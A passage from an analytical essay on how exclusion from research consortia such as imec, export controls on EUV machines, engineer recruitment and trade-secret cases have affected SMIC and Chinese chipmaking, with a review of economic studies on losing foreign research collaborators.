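McGuire also concludes that the gap grew, putting China two generations behind in 2019 and three behind in 2025. His count is reasonable, but the apparent widening depends on starting just after SMIC began 14nm production in August 2019. A few months earlier, SMIC's best process was 28nm and it was at least three generations behind.

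These figures cannot isolate the effect of lost research ties. Four dates are too few to establish a trend, and research, equipment and services all became harder to get between 2019 and 2022. One restriction even helped SMIC. When American controls stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei in 2020, SMIC gained a large, skilled customer with no other supplier to turn to. Huawei had been among the first to use each new TSMC process, and it now had a strong reason to help SMIC improve.

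The table would look the same whether the loss of research ties delayed SMIC's move to N6-like density from 2024 to 2025 or made no difference.

### Why SMIC got this far

The simplest explanation is that exclusion failed. In November 2026 Ma quoted Xiang Ligang, the head of a Beijing technology institute, who thought that SMIC's gap with the frontier was "no longer wide" and that China would replace foreign chips whether or not Washington relaxed its controls. SMIC's processes refute the strong claim that a Chinese company would need continuing access to a Western consortium to sell a 7nm-class chip. SMIC's engineers also etched finer fins than those on N6, which would be unexpected if lost know-how had badly hurt them.

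But a six-year gap at 5nm is hard to describe as "no longer wide". Even Chinese analysts who admire the Kirin 9050 Pro accept that some of the gap remains. Liu Wei, at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told Li and Ma that Apple's chips still lead in single-core speed. More importantly, SMIC's chips show only that it reached first production. It might have sold them more cheaply, or in greater numbers, if it had kept its access to imec.

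SMIC may instead have been using what it learned before it was shut out. FinFETs were the hardest new part of its 14nm process, and N+1, N+2 and N+3 all use them. SMIC developed the 14nm process in the years when it was working with imec, and Techzine describes imec's earlier work with SMIC and Huawei as intimate. This explanation is also consistent with Cabral and Leiblein's finding that chipmakers benefit from experience with the preceding process.

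The available sources don't describe what imec's engineers did in Shanghai. They may have solved the hardest problems of the 14nm process or only given occasional advice. Imec's tiny stake and its care about export controls suggest a modest role, although a company can learn a lot from a partner that owns little of it. SMIC may also owe more to TSMC than to imec. Heise repeats a widespread belief that SMIC's N+2 process is a close copy of TSMC's N7. If so, SMIC's knowledge predated its exclusion, but much of it came through people or from studying TSMC's products, and excluding SMIC from a research consortium would not have cut off either source.

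If SMIC has been relying on old knowledge, its progress should slow as that knowledge becomes less relevant. It has slowed since 2023, in the sense that N+3 only improved on the 7nm class, whereas TSMC moved from N7 to N5 in about two years. But a lack of EUV machines would slow SMIC in the same way and at the same point, so the slowdown doesn't show which of the two is the cause.

McGuire calls the controls on equipment "the single biggest constraint" on Chinese chipmaking and says China still cannot make 5nm chips without EUV. He was arguing for stricter controls, but the teardowns support his view that equipment is holding China back. SMIC uses quadruple patterning where TSMC needs only double, and SMIC's lag increases at 5nm, the generation by which TSMC, Samsung and Intel were all using EUV.

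The EUV ban explains much less of SMIC's earlier lag. TSMC made its first N7 chips with DUV machines, which SMIC could also buy, yet SMIC's first 7nm-class phone processor came five years later. SMIC had been almost as late with 14nm, before the ban. This lag of four or five years probably came from its late start with FinFETs and the time any follower needs to get a process working. Research ties could have helped with both, but they evidently hadn't closed the gap while SMIC still had them.

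The most likely account combines the last two explanations. SMIC reached the 7nm class with DUV machines it could still buy and skills it had mostly built up before 2020, and it has been unable to go much further because it lacks EUV. Exclusion from research may also have raised its costs, but published measurements of its chips would not show this.

### Too early to test exclusion

The timing limits the evidence further. Van Gerven and Techzine reported in 2024 that imec was pulling back from China. By then SMIC had been making 7nm-class chips for about three years, and the Kirin 9000S had been on sale for months. SMIC's success with N+1 and N+2 therefore can't show what effect the 2024 wind-down had. N+3 came later, but SMIC must have done much of the development before or during 2024, and imec's remaining Chinese projects were by then, in Van den hove's words, "non-critical".

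The earlier, partial closure of imec's leading-edge programmes to Chinese companies between 2019 and 2021 probably also came too late to affect the 7nm class. In 2015 TrendForce listed 14nm and 7nm among the processes imec was working on, and by 2021 imec's pilot line had moved on to 2nm and below. The research most relevant to SMIC's current chips took place while imec still welcomed Chinese companies, though the Shanghai venture formally entitled SMIC to assistance only with 14nm.

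The programmes that SMIC missed in 2020 covered research for processes that the leading chipmakers would introduce between 2023 and 2028. SMIC has been about five years behind those companies. If that gap stays the same, SMIC will need the knowledge it missed for chips it introduces between 2028 and 2033. Some general lessons about etching or new materials might have been useful sooner, but the research on new transistor designs could not have helped with a chip like the Kirin 9030, which still uses FinFETs.

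## How much process knowledge travels through people and papers

SMIC missed research around 2020 that it may not need until 2028 or later, so the knowledge has plenty of time to reach China in other ways. Engineers change jobs, researchers go home, thieves copy files, and companies publish papers and sell chips that anyone can cut open. If enough knowledge reaches China in these ways, closing the consortia to Chinese companies achieves little.

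### Liang Mong-song at TSMC, Samsung and SMIC

Hired engineers can carry the most process knowledge, because they bring skill as well as information. SMIC has relied on them from the start. Its Taiwanese founder, Richard Chang, hired a team of TSMC engineers to build the company in 2000, according to the technology news site Verdict. Fortune (2021) reports that mainland chipmakers more broadly depend on engineers from Taiwan. But hiring alone didn't bring SMIC to the frontier, and it was still a couple of generations behind fifteen years after its founding.

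SMIC's most important recruit, Liang Mong-song, arrived in 2017. He had spent 17 years at TSMC before he joined Samsung. *The Liang Mong-song Story* (Chen, 2015), an article in Taiwan's CommonWealth Magazine, reconstructs his move to Samsung from confidential judgments in TSMC's lawsuit against him.

| Joined | Company | Liang's role | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | TSMC | Senior research director | TSMC's own technology overtook IBM's in 2003, and Liang later worked on FinFETs |
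| July 2011 | Samsung | Chief technology officer of its processor division | Samsung began mass production of 14nm FinFET chips in December 2014, at least six months ahead of TSMC's 16nm |
| November 2017 | SMIC | Co-chief executive | SMIC began 14nm production in August 2019 and sold a 7nm-class chip by 2021 |

Liang left TSMC in 2009 after losing a promotion. That August he became a visiting professor at Sungkyunkwan University, which belongs to the Samsung group. Korean lawyers working for TSMC found that he taught inside Samsung's factory complex and that his ten students were experienced Samsung employees. He took a post at Samsung in 2011, and five former TSMC colleagues went with him.

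TSMC's evidence against Liang came partly from teardowns. Samsung originally got its process technology from IBM, and its 65nm chips looked like IBM's. According to outside experts whose report TSMC gave the court, Samsung's 45nm, 32nm and 28nm chips looked more and more like TSMC's, and seven important parts of the process were nearly identical. This doesn't prove that Liang passed on secrets, since Samsung could have cut open TSMC's chips and copied what it saw.

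Taiwan's courts barred Liang from disclosing TSMC's secrets and from working for Samsung until the end of 2015, according to *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015), a note by the Taiwanese law firm TIPLO. The ban on working there came in May 2014, almost three years after he joined. Samsung started mass production of its 14nm chips seven months later.

Samsung had other advantages. It could buy any machine it wanted, it had IBM's technology to build on, and it was one of imec's core partners. The case shows that a few experienced people can help a strong company overtake a rival, but not that they can replace research partners.

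Major shareholders of SMIC brought Liang in to strengthen research, according to Caixin's *Clash of Two Tech Whizzes Reflects Leading Chipmaker SMIC at Crossroads* (2020). In December 2020 he threatened to resign because the board was about to appoint his former boss at TSMC without consulting him. Bloomberg's *Shares of China’s chief chipmaker plunge after co-CEO departs without warning* (2020) reported that SMIC's shares fell by almost 10%. Liang withdrew the threat. He was still in his post in October 2026, according to *梁孟松低調神隱4年*, a report by the Taiwanese news outlet SETN.

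Chinese media published what they said was Liang's resignation letter, and Zafar gives a translation in *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted*. Liang wrote that he and more than 2,000 engineers had taken SMIC from 28nm to 7nm in three years, work that would take an average company more than ten. He was defending his record, and SMIC had been working on 14nm since 2015, before he joined. Still, 14nm production began only 21 months after he arrived. According to the letter, N+1 was also in mass production by December 2020, seven months before the first known product went on sale. If that is correct, SMIC reached the 7nm class less than three years after TSMC.

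Liang could not bring machines with him. According to the letter, SMIC had started work on the eight hardest technologies for 5nm and 3nm, but full development had to wait for an EUV machine, which SMIC still cannot buy.

Zafar also says that Liang brought 200 engineers from Samsung, but names no source. If the number is roughly right, SMIC hired something closer to a working team than a single expert, and would have gained some of the coordination that Appleyard and colleagues thought a rival could not get by recruiting individuals.

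### Former ASML engineers and the EUV prototype

China is also trying to build its own EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers. According to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), a team of these engineers in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025. By December it was generating EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

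This account depends heavily on two unnamed people. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times attacked it but did not deny that the laboratory exists, according to Asia Times.

In 2019, China began aggressively recruiting chip specialists working abroad, with signing bonuses that started at 3 million to 5 million yuan (about $420,000 to $700,000). The Shenzhen team includes recently retired engineers born in China, who know a great deal about ASML's machines and face fewer professional constraints than working engineers. Recruits received identity cards with false names. Reuters' sources said the machines would have been nearly impossible to copy without them.

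The project had components from older ASML machines and export-restricted parts from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take lithography components apart and put them back together while a camera films each desk. Even with real parts to study, the project apparently needed people who had worked with them before, which is good evidence that tacit knowledge matters.

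The recruits may also have saved a lot of time. ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercially available chips from its EUV machines came 18 years later. If the Shenzhen team produces working chips in 2030, that will be about five years after its own prototype. But producing working chips on a prototype is much easier than building a machine that a factory can run all day, and ASML also had to show that EUV lithography was possible at all.

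A shortage of suitable people limits this kind of hiring more than money does. A hundred bonuses of $700,000 would cost $70 million, a tiny part of China's public spending on chips. Each suitable person knows only part of the machine, and ASML says it lets only selected employees access its EUV knowledge.

Some of the knowledge is held by Zeiss, which makes the mirrors, rather than by ASML. Reuters' sources blame the prototype's poor performance largely on the difficulty of getting comparable optics. China has had a similar problem with DUV. Stanciuc (2026), relaying a Financial Times report in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, writes that China's leading home-grown machine uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML. A company that hires ASML's engineers gets people who know how to use Zeiss lenses, but it still has to obtain the lenses.

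China's clearest progress since then has been in DUV. In July 2026, Potkin reported in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* that the state-owned company Aishengna had begun mass production and planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The machines still needed testing and were far from matching ASML's. Potkin described the EUV prototype as still years from production.

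In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source that it said used 90% Chinese components. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) gives its output as 15 watts, compared with almost 600 watts for ASML's. If the light source's power were the only limit on speed, a machine that could expose 200 wafers an hour with 600 watts would expose five with 15 watts. Another Chinese team, at Harbin Institute of Technology, has reportedly reached about 100 watts with a different method.

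Langdao promises a commercial product within three to five years. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, said that China had announced a DUV machine a few years earlier, but he had yet to hear of a factory using it for mass production. Potkin's report suggests that mass production may now be getting closer, but Ahn's example shows how long it can take to move from a prototype to factory use.

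Even if China built a working EUV machine, SMIC's engineers would still have to develop a process for using it. They would have to choose photoresists, learn what causes defects and fit the new steps in with the old ones. Imec's partners have practised this for years.

### Researchers who return to China

Many Chinese researchers acquire skills abroad and take them home legally. Xie and Freeman estimate in *Creating and Connecting US and China Science* that researchers who had returned from the United States contributed to 38% of papers with a Chinese address in 2018. Papers with returnee authors were cited more than average. They also far outnumbered papers with both Chinese and American addresses, the usual measure of collaboration between the two countries.

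The 38% doesn't mean that returnees did 38% of the research. A paper counts if one of its authors is a returnee. If returnees make up a share r of all authors and are spread at random, the share of papers with n authors that include at least one is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With five authors per paper, r needs to be only 9% to produce a result of 38%.

The estimate also covers all scientific fields. A chemist who returns from an American university may know how to make a better photoresist, but is unlikely to have learned how TSMC finds defects on a production line. Returnees from universities are therefore a better substitute for lost university partners than for imec. Engineers who return from Intel or ASML have knowledge closer to what SMIC needs, but the estimate doesn't show how many there are.

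This route also depends on openness, which governments are now reducing. The returnees of 2018 went to the United States when its universities and laboratories welcomed them. If fewer Chinese researchers can work abroad, fewer will return with new experience, although those already back will keep teaching students and colleagues for decades.

### Stolen files

Theft can transfer an entire process recipe quickly. In August 2006, TSMC sued SMIC in California over secrets for making chips at 0.13 microns (130nm) and below. TSMC said SMIC had copied its documents "typographical error for typographical error", according to LexisNexis' case summary, *TSMC v. SMIC*. The trial began in September 2009, and the companies settled that year. Chen calls the outcome a major victory for TSMC.

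TSMC became suspicious after it cut open SMIC's chips and found them nearly identical to its own, and it sued SMIC over files it alleged were stolen. If the allegations were right, the files helped SMIC make one or two generations of chips but did not keep it from falling behind later. The lawsuit may also have held SMIC back, so the limits of stolen documents may not explain the whole gap.

Huang's *Micron versus UMC and Fujian Jinhua* describes a memory-chip case that shows more of how thieves use what they take. In January 2016 the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC agreed to develop a DRAM process for Jinhua, a new Chinese company, for $700 million. UMC mostly made logic chips, but it had just hired the president of Micron's Taiwanese memory business, and he recruited two of his former employees. One of them copied Micron's secrets to a USB drive and his Google Drive in the days before he resigned,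 and started at UMC two days after leaving Micron.

In 2020 a Taiwanese court fined UMC NT$100 million (a little over $3 million) and sentenced three men to prison terms of 4.5 to 6.5 years. An appeal court cut the fine to NT$20 million and acquitted one of the men. In August 2022 Taiwan's supreme court sent the charges against all three back for another hearing, and the charges were still pending in September 2023.

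UMC was to develop the process for Jinhua in Taiwan, with former Micron staff on the team, and then transfer it to China. Jinhua evidently expected to pay for people and development work even though much of the information already existed in files. The United States put Jinhua on the Entity List in October 2018, which cut it off from American machines, so the case doesn't show how much the stolen knowledge would have helped.

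Courts also struggle to undo a leak. ASML won an $845 million judgment in 2019 against a former engineer accused of stealing its secrets, according to Reuters. He filed for bankruptcy and still operates in Beijing with support from the Chinese government.

### What papers, patents and teardowns leave out

When chipmakers present a new process at a conference, they usually give its density and speed, often only in comparison with their previous process. They seldom give the temperature, gas mixture and duration of each step, and they say little about experiments that failed. A competitor can learn which direction to take but has to find the settings itself.

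Lin Nan, for example, worked for ASML's research division from October 2015 until April 2021, when he moved to a state laboratory in Shanghai. Reuters reports that his team there filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. The team also published a paper on how efficiently a laser can produce EUV light from molten tin. Asia Times reports that the team converted 3.42% of the laser's energy into usable EUV light, compared with 3.2% in a similar Dutch experiment in 2019. The commercial standard is 5.5%. The team used a solid-state laser, whereas ASML uses carbon dioxide lasers.

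Other researchers can use that result, but conversion efficiency is only one part of a light source's power:

EUV power = energy per laser pulse × pulses per second × conversion efficiency

The laser's maximum pulse energy was 0.6 joules. If the published efficiency of 3.42% held at that energy, each pulse would produce about 0.02 joules of EUV light. The source would emit about 0.2 watts at ten pulses a second. At 50,000 a second, the rate of ASML's machines, it would emit about 1,000 watts, but the laser would need an average power of 30 kilowatts. The efficiency would be the same in both cases, so it isn't a measure of the source's power, or of how long the source can run before tin dirties the mirrors. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer who now works at SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that the tests of real progress would be power, reliability and contamination.

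Patents have a similar weakness. A patent must explain an invention well enough for a specialist to reproduce it, but it can cover a wide range of temperatures or thicknesses without disclosing which values a factory uses. TSMC's lawyers said Liang had invented some of the company's patented FinFET technology. Samsung still wanted to hire him, even though its engineers could read those patents.

Teardowns reveal what a rival has made. In Samsung's 28nm chips, TSMC's experts found diamond-shaped regions of silicon-germanium, an alloy that speeds up some transistors. TSMC's chips had them too, while IBM's were U-shaped. Anyone with a good electron microscope could have seen the diamonds, but to copy them they would have had to find an etching process that makes the same shape in billions of transistors without damaging anything nearby.

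According to the same report, structural analysis alone might not show whether a 14nm or 16nm chip came from Samsung or TSMC. Even with chips that similar, the two companies' yields could differ.

### The departures of October 2022

If foreign staff have skills that Chinese companies can't replace, those companies should suffer when the staff leave. The October 2022 US licensing rule for American citizens and residents provides a rough test of this.

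Americans then resigned from the memory makers YMTC and CXMT and at least two other Chinese organisations, according to Evertiq's *The impact of US sanctions on the Chinese semiconductor landscape*. The American toolmakers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research also withdrew their American employees. The research firm IDTechEx, which Evertiq cites, estimated that 43 American executives worked at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. The founder of AMEC, one of China's largest toolmakers, was a US citizen, and at least six of its other senior managers and engineers were Chinese Americans. IDTechEx thought short-term disruption was inevitable.

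If there was any disruption, it did not stop the industry's progress. Eleven months later, Huawei released a phone with a chip made with SMIC's N+2 process. AMEC is best known for etching machines, which are now among Chinese toolmakers' strongest products in the domestic market. Chinese companies could evidently carry on with far fewer Americans, though it is unclear how many left for good and who took over their work.

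This is weaker evidence against the importance of know-how than it looks. A company can lose its foreign experts and still keep much of their knowledge for years, because they have already taught it to their colleagues. SMIC had also probably done most of N+2's development before October 2022. And the withdrawal was incomplete, since according to McGuire, allied toolmakers still had staff at SMIC in 2025.

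The test would have been hard to read even if progress had stopped, because the same rules cut off advanced American machines.

### Whether leaks arrive in time

The importance of ASML veterans in Shenzhen supports the first step in the argument for exclusion, that advanced chipmaking depends on tacit knowledge. But it also means closing consortia is not enough, because Chinese companies can hire people who already have that knowledge. Governments would need to restrict hiring too, and they have made only modest attempts. Huang reports that Taiwan bans unauthorised advertisements for jobs in mainland China, with fines of up to NT$500,000 (about $16,000). China's signing bonuses start at more than twenty-five times the maximum fine. The Netherlands is developing rules that would require research institutions to screen staff who could access sensitive technology.

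Consortium research may leak more easily than a company's own process. TSMC can keep its recipes among its own employees, but an imec programme can have dozens of corporate partners, and an engineer from any of them could later join a Chinese company. Imec's contracts limit what each partner sees, but engineers who leave still remember which approaches failed.

Leaks are still a poor substitute for membership in a research consortium. A recruit's inside knowledge stops growing when he leaves his old employer, while a consortium member keeps receiving new results. A recruit also knows only part of the process, whereas a consortium brings chipmakers together with the companies that supply their lenses, machines and chemicals. Secrecy makes it harder to share what each recruit knows. Inside Huawei, teams on the most sensitive chip work do not know what the others are doing.

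Whether these disadvantages slow SMIC depends on when it needs the knowledge. Imec's research is three to eight years ahead of the market and SMIC is about five years behind it, so SMIC would use the results in production eight to thirteen years after the research. If SMIC needs the results three years before production to develop its own process, that leaves five to ten years for them to leak.

Process knowledge has sometimes leaked quickly enough to be useful. Samsung began making 14nm FinFET chips in December 2014, Liang joined SMIC less than three years later, and SMIC was making its own 14nm chips by August 2019, less than five years after Samsung. But SMIC could buy all the machines it needed and was working with imec. EUV is taking much longer. The first commercial chips made with ASML's EUV machines appeared in 2019, so China would be nine years behind even if it met the more optimistic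 target of 2028.

Exclusion from imec may therefore do little harm to a company that stays five years behind, at least for knowledge it can get from papers, teardowns and recruits. It should hurt SMIC more if SMIC tries to close the gap, because a company that learns from rivals' former employees and finished products usually has to wait until those rivals have done the work. Exclusion might then help keep SMIC from catching up without pushing it further behind. SMIC's record can't confirm this, because the company was already four or five years behind when imec was still open to it.

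## Measured effects of cutting research ties

SMIC lost research partners, machines and services within a few years of each other, and no similar Chinese chipmaker kept all three. Economists therefore study larger groups of scientists or companies, in which some lost foreign colleagues or goods and others did not. None of these studies follows a chip process, but some separate the effects of losing colleagues from those of losing goods better than a study of SMIC could.

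Most studies of cutting research ties use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a comparison group. Jia, Roberts and colleagues used it to study American scientists with Chinese collaborators. In these studies, an outcome that "fell" ended up lower than the change in the comparison group would predict.

The method works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy. Researchers can't check that directly, so they check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in the years before the policy. Even if they did, the estimate includes the effect of anything else that affected only one group at the same time as the policy.

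### Chinese scientists who lost American co-authors

In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage. Many of its cases concerned other matters, mostly researchers' failure to disclose Chinese posts or income while taking federal grants. The campaign had made joint work with China risky for American scientists by the time the department ended it in early 2022. In a 2021 survey at leading American universities, 16% of scientists who had recently done research involving China said they had ended or suspended a collaboration early or unexpectedly. Because the campaign targeted people and grants and did little to restrict equipment for Chinese laboratories, it comes closer than SMIC's case to isolating the effect of losing research ties.

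*Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of American restrictions on researchers in China. It compared 23,662 researchers who had relied heavily on American co-authors between 2008 and 2012, and had no European ones, with 17,858 who had relied on European co-authors and had no American ones. Both groups worked in China's fast-growing research system, so comparing them should largely cancel out its general growth. The estimates run to 2021 and cover all the American restrictions that began in 2018, including the health agency's investigations.

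After 2018, the first group wrote fewer papers with Americans. They found new co-authors as often as before, but the replacements had slightly weaker publication records. The number of papers they published hardly changed. Citations to their work fell by 6%, and their papers in top journals (the most cited 5% in each field) fell by about 9%. Such papers are rare, so the 9% fall amounts to one fewer top-journal paper a year for roughly every 60 researchers.

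Both percentages are less certain than they look. The two groups' citations had not moved in parallel before 2018, so part of the 6% may reflect an older difference between them. The result for top journals doesn't have this problem, but it depends on which journals are counted as top. If they are chosen using a ranking from Scopus, the database the study used, the loss is only about 2% and could easily be zero. Still, the affected researchers wrote about 14% fewer papers that reached the most cited 1%, and the two groups had moved in parallel on that measure before 2018. The quality of the affected researchers' work probably declined, but the size of the decline is uncertain.

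### From affected researchers to the whole country

The losses that Aghion and colleagues measured directly add up to about 355 top-journal papers a year, or around 1% of China's output in 2017. Their sample leaves out many researchers who had worked with Americans, including everyone who also had European co-authors. To estimate the national loss, they used a rough calculation:

national loss = fall in the American share of authorship × multiplier

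The multiplier comes from the sample. If one of a paper's four authors is American, the American share of that paper is a quarter. Each researcher lost 0.004 top-journal papers a year when papers are counted by their American share, and 0.016 when they are counted whole, which is four times as much. This ratio would result if losing one author in four usually meant losing the whole paper.

The American share of China's top-journal papers fell from 12% in 2017 to 7% in 2021, while the European share hardly changed. Multiplying this five-point drop by four gives a loss of about 20%. On this estimate, China would have published 72,000 such papers in 2021 without the restrictions, instead of 60,000. For all papers, the American share fell by only 1.1 points, and a multiplier of 3.7 gives a loss of about 4%.

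The 20% estimate is probably too high. Its multiplier comes from researchers who depended heavily on Americans and had no European partners, and researchers with more partners could presumably save more projects. The American share can also fall because Chinese scientists publish more on their own, without any joint project ending. Even with a loss of this size, China's output of top papers kept rising and overtook the United States'. Aghion and colleagues say the restrictions may have reduced output somewhat but did not change its upward trend.

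The third of researchers with the best citation records lost about 13% of their citations, roughly twice the percentage loss of the middle third. The number of papers fell most in fields such as materials science, energy and chemical engineering, where American work dominates and good replacements are hard to find. Materials science and chemical engineering also supply much of the knowledge behind photoresists and thin films.

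The American partner's role mattered too. In most laboratory sciences, the last author listed on a paper is the senior scientist who guided the work and provided the resources. Researchers who had relied mainly on Americans in that role published 23% fewer papers in top journals, while those whose American co-authors had mostly played supporting roles saw no measurable decline. The first group's trend already differed from its comparison group's before 2018, so the 23% drop may partly reflect an older trend. But the pattern makes sense, because someone who runs measurements is easier to replace than someone who knows which experiments are worth doing.

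The loss per researcher is similar on the American side. Stanford SCCEI's *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?* reports that citations fell 7.1% for scientists with collaborators in China. In *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) find that scientists with Chinese co-authors received 17.5% less federal funding.

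### Smaller effects in other studies

*Influence of political tensions on scientific productivity, citation impact, and knowledge combinations* (Li and Wang, 2024) also examines Chinese scientists who had worked with Americans. It too reports fewer papers and citations after the China Initiative, and it finds that the papers became less novel and drew on a narrower mix of fields. The losses were larger for scientists at prestigious institutions. According to Aghion and colleagues, however, these losses are considerably smaller than the ones they found themselves.

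Aghion and colleagues blame Li and Wang's choice to match scientists on how much they had published just before the policy. They are a rival team, but their logic is sound. Suppose the affected scientists always publish one paper a year, and the others average one every two years. Matching would select those of the others who happened to publish every year before 2018. Afterwards, this comparison group would return to an average of half a paper a year. The affected scientists would then seem to have gained half a paper a year relative to them, even if the policy had no effect. This kind of matching can therefore hide a real loss.

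The two studies also differ on who replaced American collaborators. Li and Wang found more papers with purely Chinese teams and more with partners in other countries. Aghion and colleagues found no shift towards purely Chinese teams among the researchers they followed, and suggest that Europe may have gained most. *The displacement effects of US-China political tensions* (Geng, Wu and Chen, 2025) examines how the China Initiative displaced both international and domestic collaboration. If most of the replacements were European, Chinese scientists would lose more from a second round of restrictions that included Europe.

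Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) find in *Building a Wall Around Science* that scientists in China now cite American research less often, but that their productivity, unlike that of ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States, has not declined. This seems to contradict the finding that Chinese scientists suffered. But an earlier version of the study, as Aghion and colleagues describe it, compared Chinese scientists who cited American papers with those who cited British ones. Scientists who cite American work may never have had an American colleague, and they can still read American journals. The explanation may be that losing a collaborator harms scientists in a way that drawing less on a country's published work does not, at least within a few years. That would fit the idea that collaborators share knowledge that papers leave out.

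*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) examines a more severe case, the collapse of scientific contact between the two sides in the First World War and the boycott of scientists from Germany and the other Central Powers that followed. Scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad then published less in top journals than those who had relied on research from home. The effect was largest for those who had relied on the very best foreign work. These scientists had trouble getting foreign journals as well as meeting foreign colleagues, whereas Chinese engineers today can download nearly any published paper. A full cut-off of scientific knowledge can do serious damage, but exclusion from imec's programmes is a much narrower restriction.

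### Chinese companies on the Entity List

Companies are closer to chipmaking than university scientists are. In *Technological Decoupling?*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2025) found 182 Chinese companies from the Entity List in a worldwide patent database. They compared listed companies with unlisted ones with similar patent records in the same industries. Their main estimate uses companies that Washington listed between 2013 and 2019, a period that includes Huawei's listing but not SMIC's.

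Companies applied for 9.9% fewer patents after they were listed. The decline was 14.0% when patents were weighted by later citations. Listed companies also worked less with American inventors, and most of the decline in patents came from companies that had worked with them before listing. In the October 2024 version, Cao and colleagues said these companies accounted "entirely" for the decline, but by January 2025 they had changed this to "primarily".

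Companies without earlier American collaborators applied for more patents after listing. The increase seems to have come from companies filing in years when they would otherwise have filed nothing. Among companies that did file in a given year, the change was too small to distinguish from zero.

This is the best evidence that losing colleagues, rather than goods, reduces a company's inventions. It is not conclusive, because companies did not end up with American inventors at random. Companies that hire or work with Americans may also use more American software and components, and so lose more when the supply is cut off. Some of the American inventors may also have been the company's own employees in the United States, and losing them differs from losing an outside partner such as imec.

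Overall, patenting fell less at companies in the top tenth of their industry by earlier patents, though their applications abroad fell about as much as other companies' did. Patenting also fell less in industries closer to the American technological frontier. Companies in fields that supplied ideas to the sanctioned fields applied for more patents, while those in fields that drew on them applied for fewer. Cao and colleagues doubt that the sanctions will have a strong negative effect in the long run, because China's own capacity to innovate is growing.

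Other studies of the Entity List reach the opposite conclusion. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) cites several that found companies became more innovative after being listed. Some of these studies use research intensity, which is research spending divided by total assets, so it can rise without any extra research if assets shrink. Albertson and colleagues found that listing cut companies' assets by 36% on average. If a company kept spending $10 million on research while its assets fell from $100 million to $64 million, its research intensity would rise from 10% to about 16%.

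Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found that listed companies' assets fell but their research spending did not clearly change. Companies that faced near-automatic refusal of export licences also received more government money, which may have protected their research budgets. The fall in assets does not explain why other studies found more patents, though those studies cover different periods.

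An average effect may also be a poor guide to SMIC. Albertson and colleagues found that listing cut the average company's revenue by 58%, but SMIC's revenue reached a record in 2026.

### A rule that stopped goods but not colleagues

In June 2007, the United States restricted exports to China of civilian goods that could help China's military. The rule did not stop Chinese researchers from working with Americans. The draft covered 77 categories of goods, but officials dropped 18 of them after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported the controlled goods with companies that had imported only the dropped ones.

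Affected companies' imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5%. They bought some replacements from other countries, but their total imports of these goods still fell by more than half. Their research spending then rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Applications increased both in fields related to the controlled goods and in other fields, and the response came mainly from private companies.

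Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods seem to have responded even more strongly, with a 361% rise in related patent applications. But the rise was from a very low base, and amounted to about seven more applications a year for every hundred suppliers. The study identified suppliers from 2014 tax records, the earliest available, so it omits those that failed before 2014 and may include some that found their customers only after the rule took effect.

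The result for companies that had imported the goods is stronger, but the two groups of importers may have differed from the start. Officials dropped categories partly because the goods mattered less to the military or because China could buy them elsewhere. When Liu and colleagues matched companies more closely on size, growth and earlier research, the rise in patents remained clear, but the rise in research spending could have been due to chance. The patent applications also include utility patents, which usually protect smaller inventions.

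The data end in 2013, and Liu and colleagues focus on how much companies spent and patented. They do not establish whether the extra work led to lasting improvements in technology. The affected companies' sales fell by 3.4%.

### Lost goods and lost colleagues

Although the results point in different directions, they don't have to contradict each other.

| Study | What Chinese researchers or companies lost | Result |
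|---|---|---|
| Aghion and colleagues | American co-authors | 6% fewer citations, about 9% fewer top-journal papers |
| Cao and colleagues | American goods, technology and co-inventors | 9.9% fewer patents |
| Liu and colleagues | American goods | 41.3% more patents |

When a company can no longer import a component, it has a reason to develop its own, and Chinese suppliers have a new market. When a scientist loses an American colleague, no such market appears, and the next project has one fewer person with useful skills. A simple equation shows how the two losses combine:

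new inventions = effort × inventions per unit of effort

Losing goods mainly leads a company to increase its effort, while losing colleagues mainly reduces what each unit of effort produces. If a hypothetical company lost both and raised its effort by 20%, but each unit of effort produced 25% less, its output would fall by 10% (1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9). If it raised its effort by 50% instead, its output would rise by about 12%. The Entity List takes away both goods and colleagues, so it could raise or lower output, depending on the company. That may be one reason studies of it disagree.

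Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the studies differ in other ways. Many of the importers in 2007 were ordinary manufacturers that could make progress by catching up with existing products. A scientist who publishes in top journals has to find something new, which is harder without good partners. The period matters too, because China had far more money and trained researchers in 2018 than in 2007.

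Imec's withdrawal and the planned NSF rule deprive Chinese researchers of colleagues without creating a gap in the market for Chinese suppliers. The results in Aghion and colleagues are therefore a better guide to the effect of these measures than those in Liu and colleagues, which are evidence about the equipment bans.

### Where China's ideas come from

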